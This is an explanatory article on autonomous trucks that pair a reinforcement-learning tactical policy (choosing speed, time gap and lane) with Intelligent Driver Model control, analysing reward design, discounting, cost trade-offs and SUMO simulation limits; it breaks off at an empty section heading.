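# Reinforcement learning for tactical decisions and physics-based low-level control in autonomous trucks

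## How the driving task of an automated truck is divided

An automated truck is a heavy goods vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. On a motorway, that means holding a speed, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, staying in lane and occasionally changing lanes. Engineers usually divide this work between several programs, and one approach pairs machine learning with conventional control. In the tactical layer, a policy trained in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, chooses the truck's desired speed, following gap and lane. Beneath it, a low-level controller built on an explicit model of vehicle motion turns each choice into acceleration and steering. The interface between the two consists of the commands, timing and status information that pass between them.

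Most of the direct evidence on trucks built this way comes from simulation studies by one group at Chalmers University of Technology and the truck maker Volvo, which employs several of the researchers.

### Strategic, tactical and operational driving

The terms for dividing the driving task come from research on human drivers, in particular a 1985 review of driver behaviour models by J. A. Michon. They were adopted by SAE International, the engineering society whose levels 0 to 5 are the usual scale for driving automation. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2018) describes strategic effort as deciding whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding whether to overtake or choosing a suitable speed. Operational effort is making split-second corrections to steering,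 brakes and accelerator to stay in lane or avoid a hazard. SAE International (2021) kept this wording and grouped the tactical and operational levels as the "dynamic driving task", which excludes the strategic level.

Suppose a truck carrying a load to another city comes up behind a car doing 20 m/s (72 km/h). A dispatcher or a routing program made the strategic decisions hours earlier, choosing this motorway and a delivery time. The tactical decision is whether to follow or pass. To follow, the truck needs only a time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the truck's own speed. Two seconds at 20 m/s is 40 m. To pass, the tactical layer has to find a moment when the left lane is free, signal, command the lane change, raise the desired speed, and later command the return. The operational level controls the steering and pedals. In the simulations in *Tactical decision making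 for autonomous trucks by deep reinforcement learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026), the lanes are 3.2 m wide and the truck moves sideways at 0.8 m/s, so a lane change takes 4 s, in which a truck at 20 m/s travels 80 m. When the truck stays in its lane, the policy makes a choice once a second and the speed controller recalculates the acceleration ten times a second.

The two lower levels, operational and tactical, overlap. SAE International's 2018 list puts steering and acceleration control at the operational level and manoeuvre planning at the tactical level, but it assigns the response to objects and events to both. Braking for a car that cuts in is such a response, so a designer has to decide which layer does it. In the Chalmers arrangement, the low-level controller does it because it monitors the gap continuously, while the policy takes observations only once a second.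 The taxonomy does not settle such choices, and its current edition, from September 2026, states that it is not a safety standard (SAE International, 2026).

### What sets a truck apart from a car

The most important factor is the truck's mass, which Pathare and colleagues set to 40,000 kg in their simulation. Accelerating that mass at 1 m/s² takes a force of 40,000 N, which at 25 m/s (90 km/h) requires 1,000 kW, well above what truck engines can deliver. A 1,500 kg car needs less than 40 kW for the same acceleration at that speed. Holding a steady 25 m/s takes the truck only about 84 kW, as implied by the study's figures for air drag and rolling resistance. Tactical choices that make the truck slow down and speed up again can therefore use a lot of energy. A truck that drops from 25 to 20 m/s behind a slow car must add 1.25 kWh of kinetic energy to regain its speed, about two thirds of what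 the whole 2.2 km test drive uses at a steady 22 m/s.

A truck's inertia also lengthens its braking distance. Pathare's licentiate thesis, *Efficient Tactical Decision Making for Trucks in Highway Traffic* (2026), lists longer braking distances and slower acceleration among the reasons why results for cars do not carry over to trucks. Some simulations do not reflect this difference. In *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2018) let their truck brake at up to 9 m/s², which would stop it from 25 m/s in about 35 m. Their motion model was kinematic, meaning that it tracked position and speed without reference to mass or forces, so it included the truck's length but not its weight.

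The truck, a tractor and semitrailer, was 16.5 m long, while the cars around it were 4.8 m long. At a speed advantage of 5 m/s, the extra length adds more than two seconds to every pass, and the truck needs a longer gap to move into. Pathare and colleagues also capped the truck's speed at 25 m/s in traffic that ran at 15 to 35 m/s, so a car in the next lane could approach from behind 10 m/s faster than the truck.

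A truck's trailer pivots behind the cab, and in a bend its wheels cut inside the tractor's path. Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, write that this complicates both motion planning and control, and that lane changes and merges require more cooperation from other drivers. Hauliers also face constraints that private motorists don't, such as delivery deadlines and legal limits on driving time. Pathare therefore argues that researchers should judge a truck's decisions by operating cost as well as safety.

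### Reinforcement learning in outline

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, the *reward*, after each action. For a truck, the reward might combine a small bonus for distance covered with a large penalty for a crash. The *state* is the information available to the agent at a given moment, which for a truck is its speed and lane and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The *action* is what the agent does next, such as requesting a lane change. A *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward.

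They do not add up at face value. The agent maximises the discounted return

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. The Chalmers studies commonly set γ to 0.99. A reward a hundred decisions ahead then counts for 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent, of an immediate one, which is enough to make a slow overtaking manoeuvre worth starting. The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy, and a close relative, the action-value or Q function, gives the expected return for taking a particular action first. These estimates are what let an agent trade a gain now against a loss later. Hoel and colleagues watched this develop: early in training their agent accelerated most of the time, for the immediate reward, and ran into the vehicles ahead. With more practice it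 learned to brake.

Traffic has too many possible states to list in a table, so neural networks approximate the policy, the value function or both. The truck studies use three standard algorithms, which Pathare describes in the thesis. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) learns to estimate the Q function and picks the action with the highest estimate. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) trains a policy alongside a value function and shifts the policy towards actions that turned out better than the value function predicted. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) works similarly but limits how far the policy can move in one update, which makes training more stable. All three are model-free, meaning the agent has no equations for how traffic behaves and learns only from the results of its actions.

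### What an explicit model offers

A model-based controller has explicit equations. The usual speed controller in the truck studies, the Intelligent Driver Model, calculates acceleration from the truck's speed, its gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed between them. Most of its six parameters are familiar to engineers, such as the desired time gap or a comfortable rate of braking. Engineers can set the acceleration to zero and solve for the distance at which the truck settles behind a vehicle moving at a steady speed. They can also calculate how changing the time gap affects that distance at every speed before running any simulations.

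Hoel and colleagues trained two networks to choose both speed and lane. The simpler one passes 27 inputs through two layers of 512 units to six outputs. It has about 280,000 fitted numbers, none of which represents a gap or a braking rate. The network is strictly a formula too, but nobody can work out by hand how it will behave in traffic. Engineers can run it on thousands of cases and count the failures, but Hamze and colleagues call its behaviour unpredictable in situations unlike those in its training. Hoel and colleagues conceded that functional safety is hard to guarantee for a learned decision function, and pointed to the common practice of having a separate safety layer verify each planned trajectory before the vehicle executes it.

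A controller that can be analysed is not necessarily safe. A proof about its formula holds only when the proof's assumptions do, and if the real brakes deliver less braking than the formula commands, the truck stops later than calculated. Hamze and colleagues make a related criticism of the fixed rule-based controller in the group's earlier work, saying that it does not enforce the explicit constraints that an optimising controller can impose.

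### The alternatives to a split

A designer could train a single policy to do the whole driving task, and around 2018 many researchers were trying to do so. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) describes the revived interest in end-to-end driving, in which a network goes straight from camera images to low-level control, but notes that most practical systems still confined deep learning to a restricted part. Hoel and colleagues observe that foreseeing every traffic situation and coding a response to each would be slow and error-prone, if it were possible at all. A learned policy does not need these hand-coded responses, but there is no assurance that its output will respect a physical limit or a safe distance.

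Pathare credits fully rule-based driving with interpretability, predictable behaviour and real-time speed, but faults it for adapting poorly and being too cautious in complicated traffic. Fully optimisation-based driving usually uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a model and applies only the first. MPC can treat speed limits and safe distances as hard constraints, but it needs a decent prediction of what other drivers will do, and planning further ahead takes more computing time. Hamze and colleagues point out that a short planning horizon can produce poor driving unless the controller has a good estimate of the costs beyond it.

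The split assigns each method to the part of the task that suits it. Reinforcement learning handles decisions that are hard to write down as rules, such as whether to overtake given the traffic and the truck's load, while physics-based controllers handle more easily specified actions, such as closing a gap smoothly. Pathare and colleagues also cite efficiency as a reason for the split. In earlier systems, the agent adjusted acceleration or braking step by step and could take a long time to reach full speed, even on an empty road. If the agent instead sets a desired speed, a controller designed for the task handles the acceleration.

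### From learned cruise control to trucks

Two-level designs with a learned component are older than the truck studies. Pathare and colleagues trace them to work on adaptive cruise control, which automatically slows a vehicle to keep a gap to the one ahead. In 2011 Desjardins and Chaib-draa used learning in the lower level, where a trained agent controlled the steering, brakes and throttle while a coordination layer above it chose between following and changing lanes. In 2013 Zhao and colleagues instead used a learned upper controller to choose an acceleration and a conventional lower one to convert it into pedal commands. In 2020 Yang and colleagues used learning to tune the gains of a classical feedback controller for vehicles in a platoon, and in 2021 Das and Won had an agent choose the following gap while a lower controller maintained it. These last two designs are the closest to the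 one used in trucks, but both focus on speed and don't cover lane changes.

The Chalmers and Volvo work relevant here begins with Hoel and colleagues in 2018, whose results complicate the case for this split. They compared an agent that chose only the lane, while the Intelligent Driver Model controlled speed, with an agent that chose both. With the better of their two network designs, neither agent crashed in the final tests, and the agent with full control scored 1.10 on an index of progress relative to a conventional driver model, against 1.01 for the lane-only agent. They concluded that decisions about speed and lane should not be completely separate. With the plainer network, however, the lane-only agent was safer, finishing 98 per cent of its drives without a collision, compared with 86 per cent for the full-control agent.

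The later arrangement partly answers the 2018 objection. Its policy no longer commands acceleration, but one learner still chooses the desired speed, time gap and lane together. Pathare and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 conference paper and extended it in the 2026 article with a reward based on the truck's operating costs. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) keeps the two layers and trains a policy whose balance between safety, energy and time an operator can change without retraining. In October 2026 Hamze and colleagues divided the task differently. In their design an MPC picks the acceleration and the lane, and the learned network only estimates the costs beyond the planning horizon.

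The two-layer studies share a safety argument. Pathare reasons that learned policies carry uncertainties, which are dangerous in decisions as critical as speed control, so a physics-based controller should turn the policy's decisions into pedal commands. If the policy sets a higher speed behind a slow car, the controller still keeps the gap. Two hypotheses follow. Given the same truck, traffic and training, a policy that sends set-points (target values for the controller) should crash less often than one that changes the speed directly, and the remaining risk should be easier to analyse. The group's own simulations favour the first hypothesis by a wide margin. The second concerns how easily engineers can analyse the risk, so collision counts cannot establish it. Lane changes are the hard case for both, because carrying out a badly timed lane change accurately does not make it safe.

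### SUMO and what it leaves out

Most of these experiments ran in SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source traffic simulator. It is microscopic, meaning that it moves each vehicle individually instead of treating traffic as a flow. The surrounding drivers follow built-in models. The default model for speed, the Krauss model, computes the highest speed at which a driver could still avoid hitting the vehicle ahead, given reaction time and braking ability, and then adds random variation. Another model, LC2013, determines when those drivers change lanes.

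In the 2026 cost study, the truck shares the road with 15 cars and has to cover 2,200 m. Each drive, or episode, ends when the truck reaches the target, crashes, leaves the road or has made 500 decisions. Reinforcement learning requires thousands of episodes, which the researchers can run in simulation at no risk to anyone. The simulation is considerably simplified. The road is flat, although gradients strongly affect a 40-tonne vehicle, and the other traffic consists only of cars; the later multi-objective study added trucks. The stock drivers react to the truck by formula, and Pathare proposes replacing them with learned ones for more realistic interaction. SUMO also supplies exact positions and speeds, whereas a real truck relies on sensor readings. Hamze and colleagues added random errors to SUMO's values in some tests.

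These omissions matter more for the low-level controller than for the tactical policy. A simulator of lanes, gaps and speeds can reasonably test whether a policy overtakes at sensible moments, but it tests the low-level controller much less severely because it leaves out tyres, brake delays, shifting loads and the trailer's swing. Although Hamze and colleagues are concerned about trailers, they describe their truck to the controller by its position, lane, speed and a lane-change counter, with no variable for the angle between tractor and trailer.

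## The learned layer that chooses speed, gap and lane

About once a second, the tactical layer receives information about the surrounding traffic and issues one command. The behavior it learns depends on that information, the commands available to it and the reward used in training, which has proved the hardest of the three to get right.

### What the policy observes

The cost study by Pathare and colleagues describes the truck with six numbers: its speed, lane, sideways movement, two indicator states and distance to the vehicle ahead. It describes each vehicle within 200 m with seven more, which give its lengthwise and sideways position relative to the truck, relative speed, lane, sideways movement and two indicator states. With all 15 cars in range, that makes 111 numbers. A car closing from behind at 10 m/s takes 20 s to cover the 200 m, five times as long as a lane change. A truck travelling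 at 25 m/s reaches a stationary vehicle 200 m ahead in 8 s.

The agent's input already includes the positions of the surrounding cars, so listing the distance to the vehicle ahead separately adds no new information. Pathare and colleagues tested whether it helped anyway, using a single-layer agent that changed the truck's speed directly. With Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adding the distance raised the share of drives that reached the target from 61 to 70.6 per cent. The Deep Q-Network scored lower with the distance added, though it performed badly either way. PPO could in principle have worked out which car was directly ahead, but evidently did not learn to do so reliably.

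The observation omits the current set-points, which are the desired speed and time gap. When a truck follows a car doing 20 m/s, the policy receives much the same observation whether the truck's desired speed is 20 or 25 m/s. If the truck then moves into an empty lane, it stays at 20 m/s in the first case and accelerates in the second. The multi-objective study by Pathare and colleagues added the truck's position along the road and every vehicle's length and width to the observation, but not the set-points, which would take two more numbers.

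### Eight commands

Three of the eight actions set the time gap to 1, 2 or 3 s. Two raise or lower the desired speed by 1 m/s, one leaves both set-points unchanged, and two start a lane change to the left or right. The desired speed is an upper limit, so raising it behind a slow car has little effect until the road clears.

The policy can issue only one command at a time, so it cannot shorten the gap and raise the speed in the same second. Raising the desired speed from 20 to 25 m/s takes five decisions. The truck takes even longer to respond. In the multi-objective study its acceleration is at most 0.1 m/s², so each extra metre per second takes at least 10 s to gain. Most of the benefit of a speed command therefore comes long after the agent chose it, which makes it harder to learn which command produced the benefit. Pathare calls the one-at-a-time action space a simplification and plans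 to allow speed and lane commands together.

### Why a four-second action complicates discounting

Standard reinforcement learning assumes equal time steps. Here, a speed or gap command lasts 1 s and a lane change lasts 4 s, and the policy makes no other choice during that time.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out the standard treatment. They call a course of action that may last several steps an option, and show that choosing among options is a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which actions take varying amounts of time. If option o starts in state s, lasts k steps and ends in state s′, the learner should move its estimate of Q(s, o) towards

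r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′)

where the maximum runs over the options available in s′. The sum includes the rewards from all k steps, and the discount applies k times to everything that follows.

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 per second, the value of what follows a four-second lane change should be multiplied by 0.99⁴, or 0.961. An agent that discounts once per decision multiplies it by 0.99 instead, which overvalues it by about 3 per cent and slightly favours lane changes. Miscounting the rewards during the lane change can matter more. If the agent receives a point for each second at full speed but only one point for the whole lane change, it loses three points by changing lanes. If it instead receives a penalty for each second, the same mistake leaves three seconds unpenalised.

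Earlier agents from the Chalmers and Volvo group avoided the problem by choosing actions throughout a lane change. The agent in *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) chose an action every second, even though it could not abort the four-second lane change. The agent in *Combining Planning and Deep Reinforcement Learning in Tactical Decision Making* (2019), which also adjusted a set speed and a time gap, decided at every step whether to continue the lane change or return to the old lane.

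The two newer studies apply a single discount factor to decisions of different lengths. In the cost study, Pathare and colleagues list one step length, 1 s, and their reported driver costs equal the number of steps times the price of one second. Their best truck took 122 steps, for a driver cost of 1.69 euros. If a lane change counted as one step, three of its four seconds were left out of the driver cost. The effect on that result was probably small, because covering 2,197 m at the reported average of 18.36 m/s takes about 120 s, close to the 122 s counted. The multi-objective study corrects this by including 4 s of driver time and energy in the cost of each lane change. It still uses a single discount factor, now 0.98, although the factor for a four-second lane change should be 0.922. This overstates the value of what follows a lane change by about 6 per cent.

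### The basic reward

Pathare and colleagues first trained their agent with a reward that contains no money:

r = v/v_max − I_l − 10(I_c + I_nc + I_o) + 100 I_tar/T

Here v is the truck's speed and v_max is its limit of 25 m/s. Each I equals 1 when its event occurs and 0 otherwise. A lane change (l) subtracts 1 point, while a collision (c), a near collision (nc) and leaving the road (o) each subtract 10. Reaching the target (tar) adds 100 points divided by the trip time T.

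Without discounting, the speed term would give the truck no reason to hurry, because its total over a trip of fixed length without lane changes is the same at every speed. A truck at 25 m/s collects 1 point a second for 88 s, and a truck at 12.5 m/s collects half a point a second for 176 s. The arrival bonus adds only about 1.1 points at top speed. Most of the incentive to drive fast comes from discounting, which reduces the 88 points to 59 for the fast truck and 41 for the slow one. A penalty of 10 can deter crashes because a crash also ends the episode, and early in a drive the discounted points still to come are worth several times the penalty.

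The reward is based on the one Hoel and colleagues used in 2020, but it adds a bonus for arrival and drops the penalty for making others brake hard. In the 2020 version, a near collision was a time gap of less than 2.5 s to another vehicle. If the truck study kept that threshold, two of its three gap settings would lead to the near-collision penalty.

### Pricing a trip

The total-cost reward replaces points with euros:

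r = −C_el e − C_dr Δt − I_l P_l − W_c I_c P_c − W_nc I_nc P_nc − W_o I_o P_o + W_tar I_tar R_tar

Electricity costs C_el = 0.50 euros per kWh, and e is the energy used in the step. The driver costs C_dr = 50 euros an hour, and Δt is the step's duration. The penalties P are 1,000 euros for each hazard and 0.1 for a lane change, and R_tar is the revenue from a completed trip. The W factors are tunable weights.

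The energy is force times distance, with the force given by

F = ma + ½ρC_d A v² + mgC_r

on a flat road. The terms stand for acceleration, air drag and rolling resistance. At a steady 22 m/s the drag is 1,067 N and the rolling resistance 1,962 N. Over 2,200 m that takes 1.85 kWh, or 0.925 euros. The trip lasts 100 s, for which the driver costs 1.39 euros, so the total is 2.315 euros. Pathare and colleagues add a 20 per cent profit to reach a revenue of 2.78 euros.

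An ideal trip thus earns 0.46 euros, so one crash cancels the profit from more than 2,100 such trips. Yet the 1,000-euro penalty is low for a collision involving a 40-tonne truck, because it represents the owner's share of an insurance claim and leaves out the rest of the damage and any harm to people. A near collision carries the same penalty, although it normally leads to no claim.

### What changing the weights does

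At these prices, a crash costs as much as 360 trips earn. Pathare and colleagues expected this imbalance to cause trouble because an agent could avoid the penalties by driving very slowly and never arriving. They therefore trained agents with four different revenue weights and multiplied the three hazard penalties by 0.1 in every run, so even with a revenue weight of 1, a crash cost only 36 trips' revenue.

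| Revenue weight | Crash penalty in trips' revenue | Arrived | Timed out | Crashed or left road | Average speed | Energy and driver cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 2.2% | 95.2% | 2.6% | 1.75 m/s | €6.87 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 13.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% | 2.78 m/s | €6.60 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 68.2% | 29.6% | 2.2% | 11.16 m/s | €4.78 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 18.36 m/s | €3.74 |

At walking pace, the crawling truck was an obstacle on a motorway where other traffic drove at 15 m/s or faster. It crashed or left the road about once every 24 km, compared with once every 275 km for the truck trained with a weight of 20.

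Crawling does not save money either, because the driver's pay keeps adding up. Discounting, however, makes much of that expense count for less in the agent's return. If the truck stands still for all 500 steps, the driver costs 6.94 euros, but only 1.38 euros when discounted to the start at γ = 0.99. The ideal trip, including its revenue, has a discounted value of −0.44 euros. Driving properly therefore gains the agent less than a euro over standing still, and it risks a large penalty if something goes wrong.

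Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose a test that turns this into a number. It finds the probability of success, p, at which an agent would be indifferent between staying put and driving:

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return for each outcome. Take the ideal trip as the success and put the crash halfway along. With the unweighted prices, the agent should drive only if fewer than 0.15 per cent of drives end in a crash. Cutting the penalties to a tenth raises the limit to 1.5 per cent, and a revenue weight of 20 raises it to 25 per cent.

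A reward that allows a crash in every fourth drive probably helps training because a half-trained policy crashes often, though it would be alarming as a statement of what the haulier wants. If the limit is 1.5 per cent, such a policy earns more reward by hardly moving, so it gets little practice at driving. With a limit of 25 per cent, it can keep driving and improve. The finished truck's crash rate was 0.8 per cent, far below the limit its reward allowed.

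The ratio of penalty to revenue is only part of the explanation. In an earlier preprint of the study, Pathare and colleagues kept the penalties at full size and raised the revenue weight to 36. The penalty for a crash was then about ten times the revenue from a trip, and 98.8 per cent of drives arrived. In the published version, with a ratio of 7.2, only 13.6 per cent arrived. The weighted revenue was 100 euros in the preprint run and 14 euros in the published one, so the size of the arrival reward relative to the running costs seems to matter as well.

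With the weight of 20, a trip cost 3.74 euros, counting only energy and driver time, against 3.85 euros when SUMO's driver model controlled the truck. The study prices a hazard at 1,000 euros, so a hazard rate of 0.8 per cent adds 8 euros to the average trip, and one extra crash in 9,000 trips would cancel the 11-cent saving. The trip also costs more than the 2.78 euros it earns. The truck used 4.1 kWh of electricity per trip, whereas steady driving at its average speed would take about 1.65 kWh. Nearly all of the difference went into accelerating.

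### Normalisation and a staged curriculum

Choosing weights by trial and error is tedious, and the weighted costs no longer reflect the real ones. Pathare and colleagues therefore also tried training without weights. In one variant, they divided the driver and energy costs in each step by the distance the truck covered in that step, which they call normalisation.

Normalisation penalises slow driving much more heavily. Driver pay for 500 s at 2 m/s is ordinarily five times that for a 100 s trip at 22 m/s, but after normalisation the ratio is 55. The change raised the share of drives that arrived from 2.5 to 73.25 per cent and cut the share that crashed or left the road from 6.2 to 3.5 per cent. However, the normalised reward adds euros per metre to penalties in euros, so its total over a trip is not the cost of that trip.

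The researchers used curriculum learning, which starts with an easier task and adds difficulties in stages, to help the agent handle the conflicting costs. The agent first trained for 700,000 steps to avoid hazards and save driver time. The researchers then added the energy cost to the reward for the next 500,000 steps, and the arrival revenue for the final 500,000. For comparison, they trained other agents on the full reward for all 1.7 million steps. They trained five models each way and averaged the results.

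Without normalisation, average speed fell from 11.38 to 3.80 m/s and arrivals fell from 44.8 to 10.35 per cent when the curriculum added the energy cost at its second stage. Adding the revenue did not reverse this, and arrivals ended at 7.15 per cent. With normalisation, speed dropped less and then recovered, and 73.5 per cent of drives arrived, about the same as the 73.25 per cent without a curriculum. Pathare and colleagues conclude that the curriculum had no particular advantage here. One reason may be that the reward for arriving came last, after the agent had spent 1.2 million steps learning that movement brings costs and risks.

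Neither method matched the tuned weights. With those, 99.2 per cent of drives reached the target, at a cost of about 0.0017 euros per metre, compared with 0.0025 for the normalised reward.

### One policy for many trade-offs

A tuned policy embodies one balance between safety, energy and time. If electricity becomes dearer or a load becomes urgent, the haulier has to choose new weights and train again. In the multi-objective study, Pathare and colleagues keep the three concerns apart by making the reward a list of three numbers:

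r = [I_tar R_tar − I_c P_c, −C_dr Δt, −C_el e]

The entries represent safety (which here includes reaching the destination), driver cost and energy cost, in that order. A preference is a set of three weights that add up to 1. The network receives the preference and the traffic observation, and produces three scores for each of the eight actions, one per objective. Weighting these scores by the preference gives a single set of action probabilities.

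Training has to cover many preferences without spending equal effort on all of them. The algorithm begins with safety alone. In each round, it picks the preference where the current policies seem to have the most room for improvement and trains on it about half the time. It spends the other half on preferences from earlier rounds so that the network does not lose what it has learned. The method the researchers adapted estimates the room for improvement from action values, which PPO does not supply. They instead use the probabilities that the learned policies assign to each action, and call this a heuristic. A policy can assign a high probability to a poor action, so the estimate can be wrong. The main runs took 100 rounds of 10,000 steps, with a filter that blocked lane changes into gaps that were too small.

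Changing the preference weights does not change how much a crash counts against arriving, because the 1,000 euro crash penalty and the revenue, now 4.41 euros for a 3,000 m trip, are in the same entry. At every setting, a crash cancels the revenue from about 227 trips. The weights only change how much safety and arrival together count against energy and time.

To map the possible trade-offs, Pathare and colleagues tested 500 evenly spaced preferences, with five drives for each. They discarded every policy that had a collision, and every policy for which another was at least as good on all objectives and better on at least one. The remaining policies form the Pareto front, along which using less energy means taking more time.

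| Traffic around the truck | Policies on the front | Arrived in all five drives | Average speed of those | Energy and driver cost of those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 17 | 19.0–23.0 m/s | €3.74–4.15 |
| 7 vehicles | 22 | 11 | 19.4–22.1 m/s | €3.90–4.02 |
| 13 vehicles | 17 | 5 | 18.4–20.5 m/s | €3.77–3.81 |

One end of each front again contains policies that make the truck crawl. They never reach the target, but no other policy beats them on energy because they use almost none. In empty traffic, one of them averages 1.63 m/s and costs 2.95 euros, less than any trip that reaches the target, because the episode stops after 200 decisions. An operator choosing a policy from the front therefore needs to check the arrival rate before the cost.

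Pathare and colleagues checked the costs against a calculation for a truck that holds a constant speed on an empty road. Its cost per metre is

c(v) = C_dr/v + C_el(½ρC_d A v² + mgC_r)

Driver cost falls with speed and drag rises with it. Setting the derivative to zero gives

v³ = C_dr/(C_el ρC_d A)

and with this study's figures v is 24.04 m/s, at a cost of 3.68 euros for 3,000 m. The mass drops out, since rolling resistance costs the same per metre at any speed. With the drag figures from the earlier cost study, the same formula gives 28.3 m/s, above the truck's limit. In that study going faster was always cheaper for a truck at steady speed, which is further evidence that its crawling agents were not economising.

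The cheapest learned policies that arrived cost 3.74 euros, within 2 per cent of the optimum of 3.68 euros. However, they drove at about 21 m/s, and the policy that averaged 23.03 m/s cost 4.15 euros. Pathare and colleagues suggest that small speed variations at high speed may explain part of the extra energy, but the cost of accelerating is a more likely cause. Taking a 44-tonne truck from 21.15 to 24.04 m/s uses about 0.40 euros of electricity, and the higher speed then saves less than 1.5 cents per kilometre. The truck would need about 29 km to recover that cost, and the test road is 3 km long. Getting close to the optimum is also not very demanding, since the formula gives a cost within 4 per cent of the minimum for any steady speed from 19 to 25 m/s.

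Five drives per policy are enough to estimate a front roughly, but they give little evidence about safety. A policy that crashes in 10 per cent of drives has a 59 per cent chance of completing five without a collision, and one that crashes in 45 per cent still has about a 5 per cent chance. Selecting the collision-free policies from 500 candidates makes the problem worse because it favours those that happened to meet easy traffic. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that one policy crashes in fewer than 1 per cent of drives would take about 300 new drives without a crash.

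The researchers also tested how well the network follows the preference it receives, scoring it on 50 preferences in a shorter run of 500,000 steps with seven surrounding vehicles. Picking the best available policy for each preference gave an average score of 0.34. Running the policy that the network produced for that preference gave −0.30, with a standard error larger than 0.30. An older method based on Deep Q-Networks did far worse on the same two measures, scoring −0.16 and −22.7. For some preferences, the new network thus seems to contain a better policy than the one it runs when an operator requests that preference, so a haulier would have to test each setting before using it on the road.

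## Speed control and adaptive cruise control under the learned layer

A speed or gap command from the policy changes one number in the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which then recalculates the truck's acceleration every 0.1 s. No policy command sets the acceleration itself. In the cost study, Pathare and colleagues write the speed from each calculation directly into SUMO. How close the truck gets to the vehicle ahead therefore depends mostly on the IDM formula.

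### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM dates from 2000 and originally described human drivers in traffic simulations. It gives the acceleration as

dv/dt = a[1 − (v/v₀)ᵟ − (s\*/s)²]

where

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv/(2√(ab))

Here v is the truck's speed, s is the bumper-to-bumper gap to the vehicle ahead (the leader), and Δv is the speed at which the truck is closing that gap. The policy supplies the desired speed v₀ and the time gap T. Engineers fix the other four parameters: the maximum acceleration a, the comfortable braking rate b, the minimum gap s₀ and the exponent δ.

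On an empty road, the last term in the brackets is zero. The truck starts from rest with its maximum acceleration, a, and its acceleration falls to zero as its speed approaches v₀. A larger exponent δ delays this drop. With δ = 4, a truck at 80 per cent of its desired speed still has 59 per cent of its maximum acceleration.

The last term produces the braking. It squares the ratio of the desired gap s\* to the actual gap, so halving the actual gap quadruples the braking. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance, the distance the truck covers in T seconds and an allowance for closing speed.

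*Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) explains the closing-speed allowance using a stationary obstacle. To stop from speed v within a distance s, a vehicle needs a steady deceleration of at least v²/2s. When the closing speed dominates, the IDM's deceleration is the square of that required deceleration, divided by b. The truck therefore brakes more gently than necessary at first if the required deceleration is below b, and harder than necessary if it is above b. In both cases the braking then tends towards b. With b = 1.7 m/s², a truck travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary queue 200 m away needs 1.56 m/s², and this part of the formula gives 1.44 m/s². If the queue is 100 m away, the truck needs 3.1 m/s² and this part gives 5.7 m/s².

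### What the two set-points do

The cost study lists no values for the four fixed parameters, but Hoel and colleagues used a = 0.7 m/s², b = 1.7 m/s², s₀ = 2 m and δ = 4 in 2018. Suppose that a truck with these settings is travelling at 22 m/s with a desired speed of 25 m/s, and that the leader is 60 m ahead and 4 m/s slower. The speed term is (22/25)⁴ = 0.600, and the closing-speed allowance is 40.3 m. With a time gap of 1 s, the desired gap is 2 + 22 + 40.3 = 64.3 m, and the acceleration is

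0.7[1 − 0.600 − (64.3/60)²] = −0.52 m/s²

| Time gap set by the policy | Desired gap s\* | Acceleration | Gap after settling behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 64.3 m | −0.52 m/s² | 23.4 m (1.3 s) |
| 2 s | 86.3 m | −1.17 m/s² | 44.4 m (2.5 s) |
| 3 s | 108.3 m | −2.00 m/s² | 65.5 m (3.6 s) |

The policy makes the truck brake almost four times as hard when it increases the time gap from 1 to 3 s. This braking exceeds the comfortable rate of 1.7 m/s², which influences the formula's output but does not cap it. The desired speed has much less effect. Lowering it from 25 to 24 m/s changes the acceleration by 0.07 m/s², and setting it 1 m/s below the truck's current speed on an empty road causes braking of 0.14 m/s². The policy has no command for emergency braking, so any hard braking has to come from the formula.

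The last column of the table comes from setting both the acceleration and Δv to zero:

s = (s₀ + vT)/√(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

In steady following, the gap is always longer than the time-gap setting implies, and it grows without limit as the leader's speed approaches the truck's desired speed. Behind a leader at 24 m/s, a truck with a desired speed of 25 m/s and a 1 s setting drops back to 67 m, or 2.8 s. The gap therefore depends on both of the policy's set-points, desired speed and time gap. This also eases the earlier concern about the near-collision penalty, because behind a leader at 22 m/s the truck settles at 3.3 s with the 2 s setting, well above the 2.5 s threshold in the 2020 reward.

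### When the formula avoids collisions

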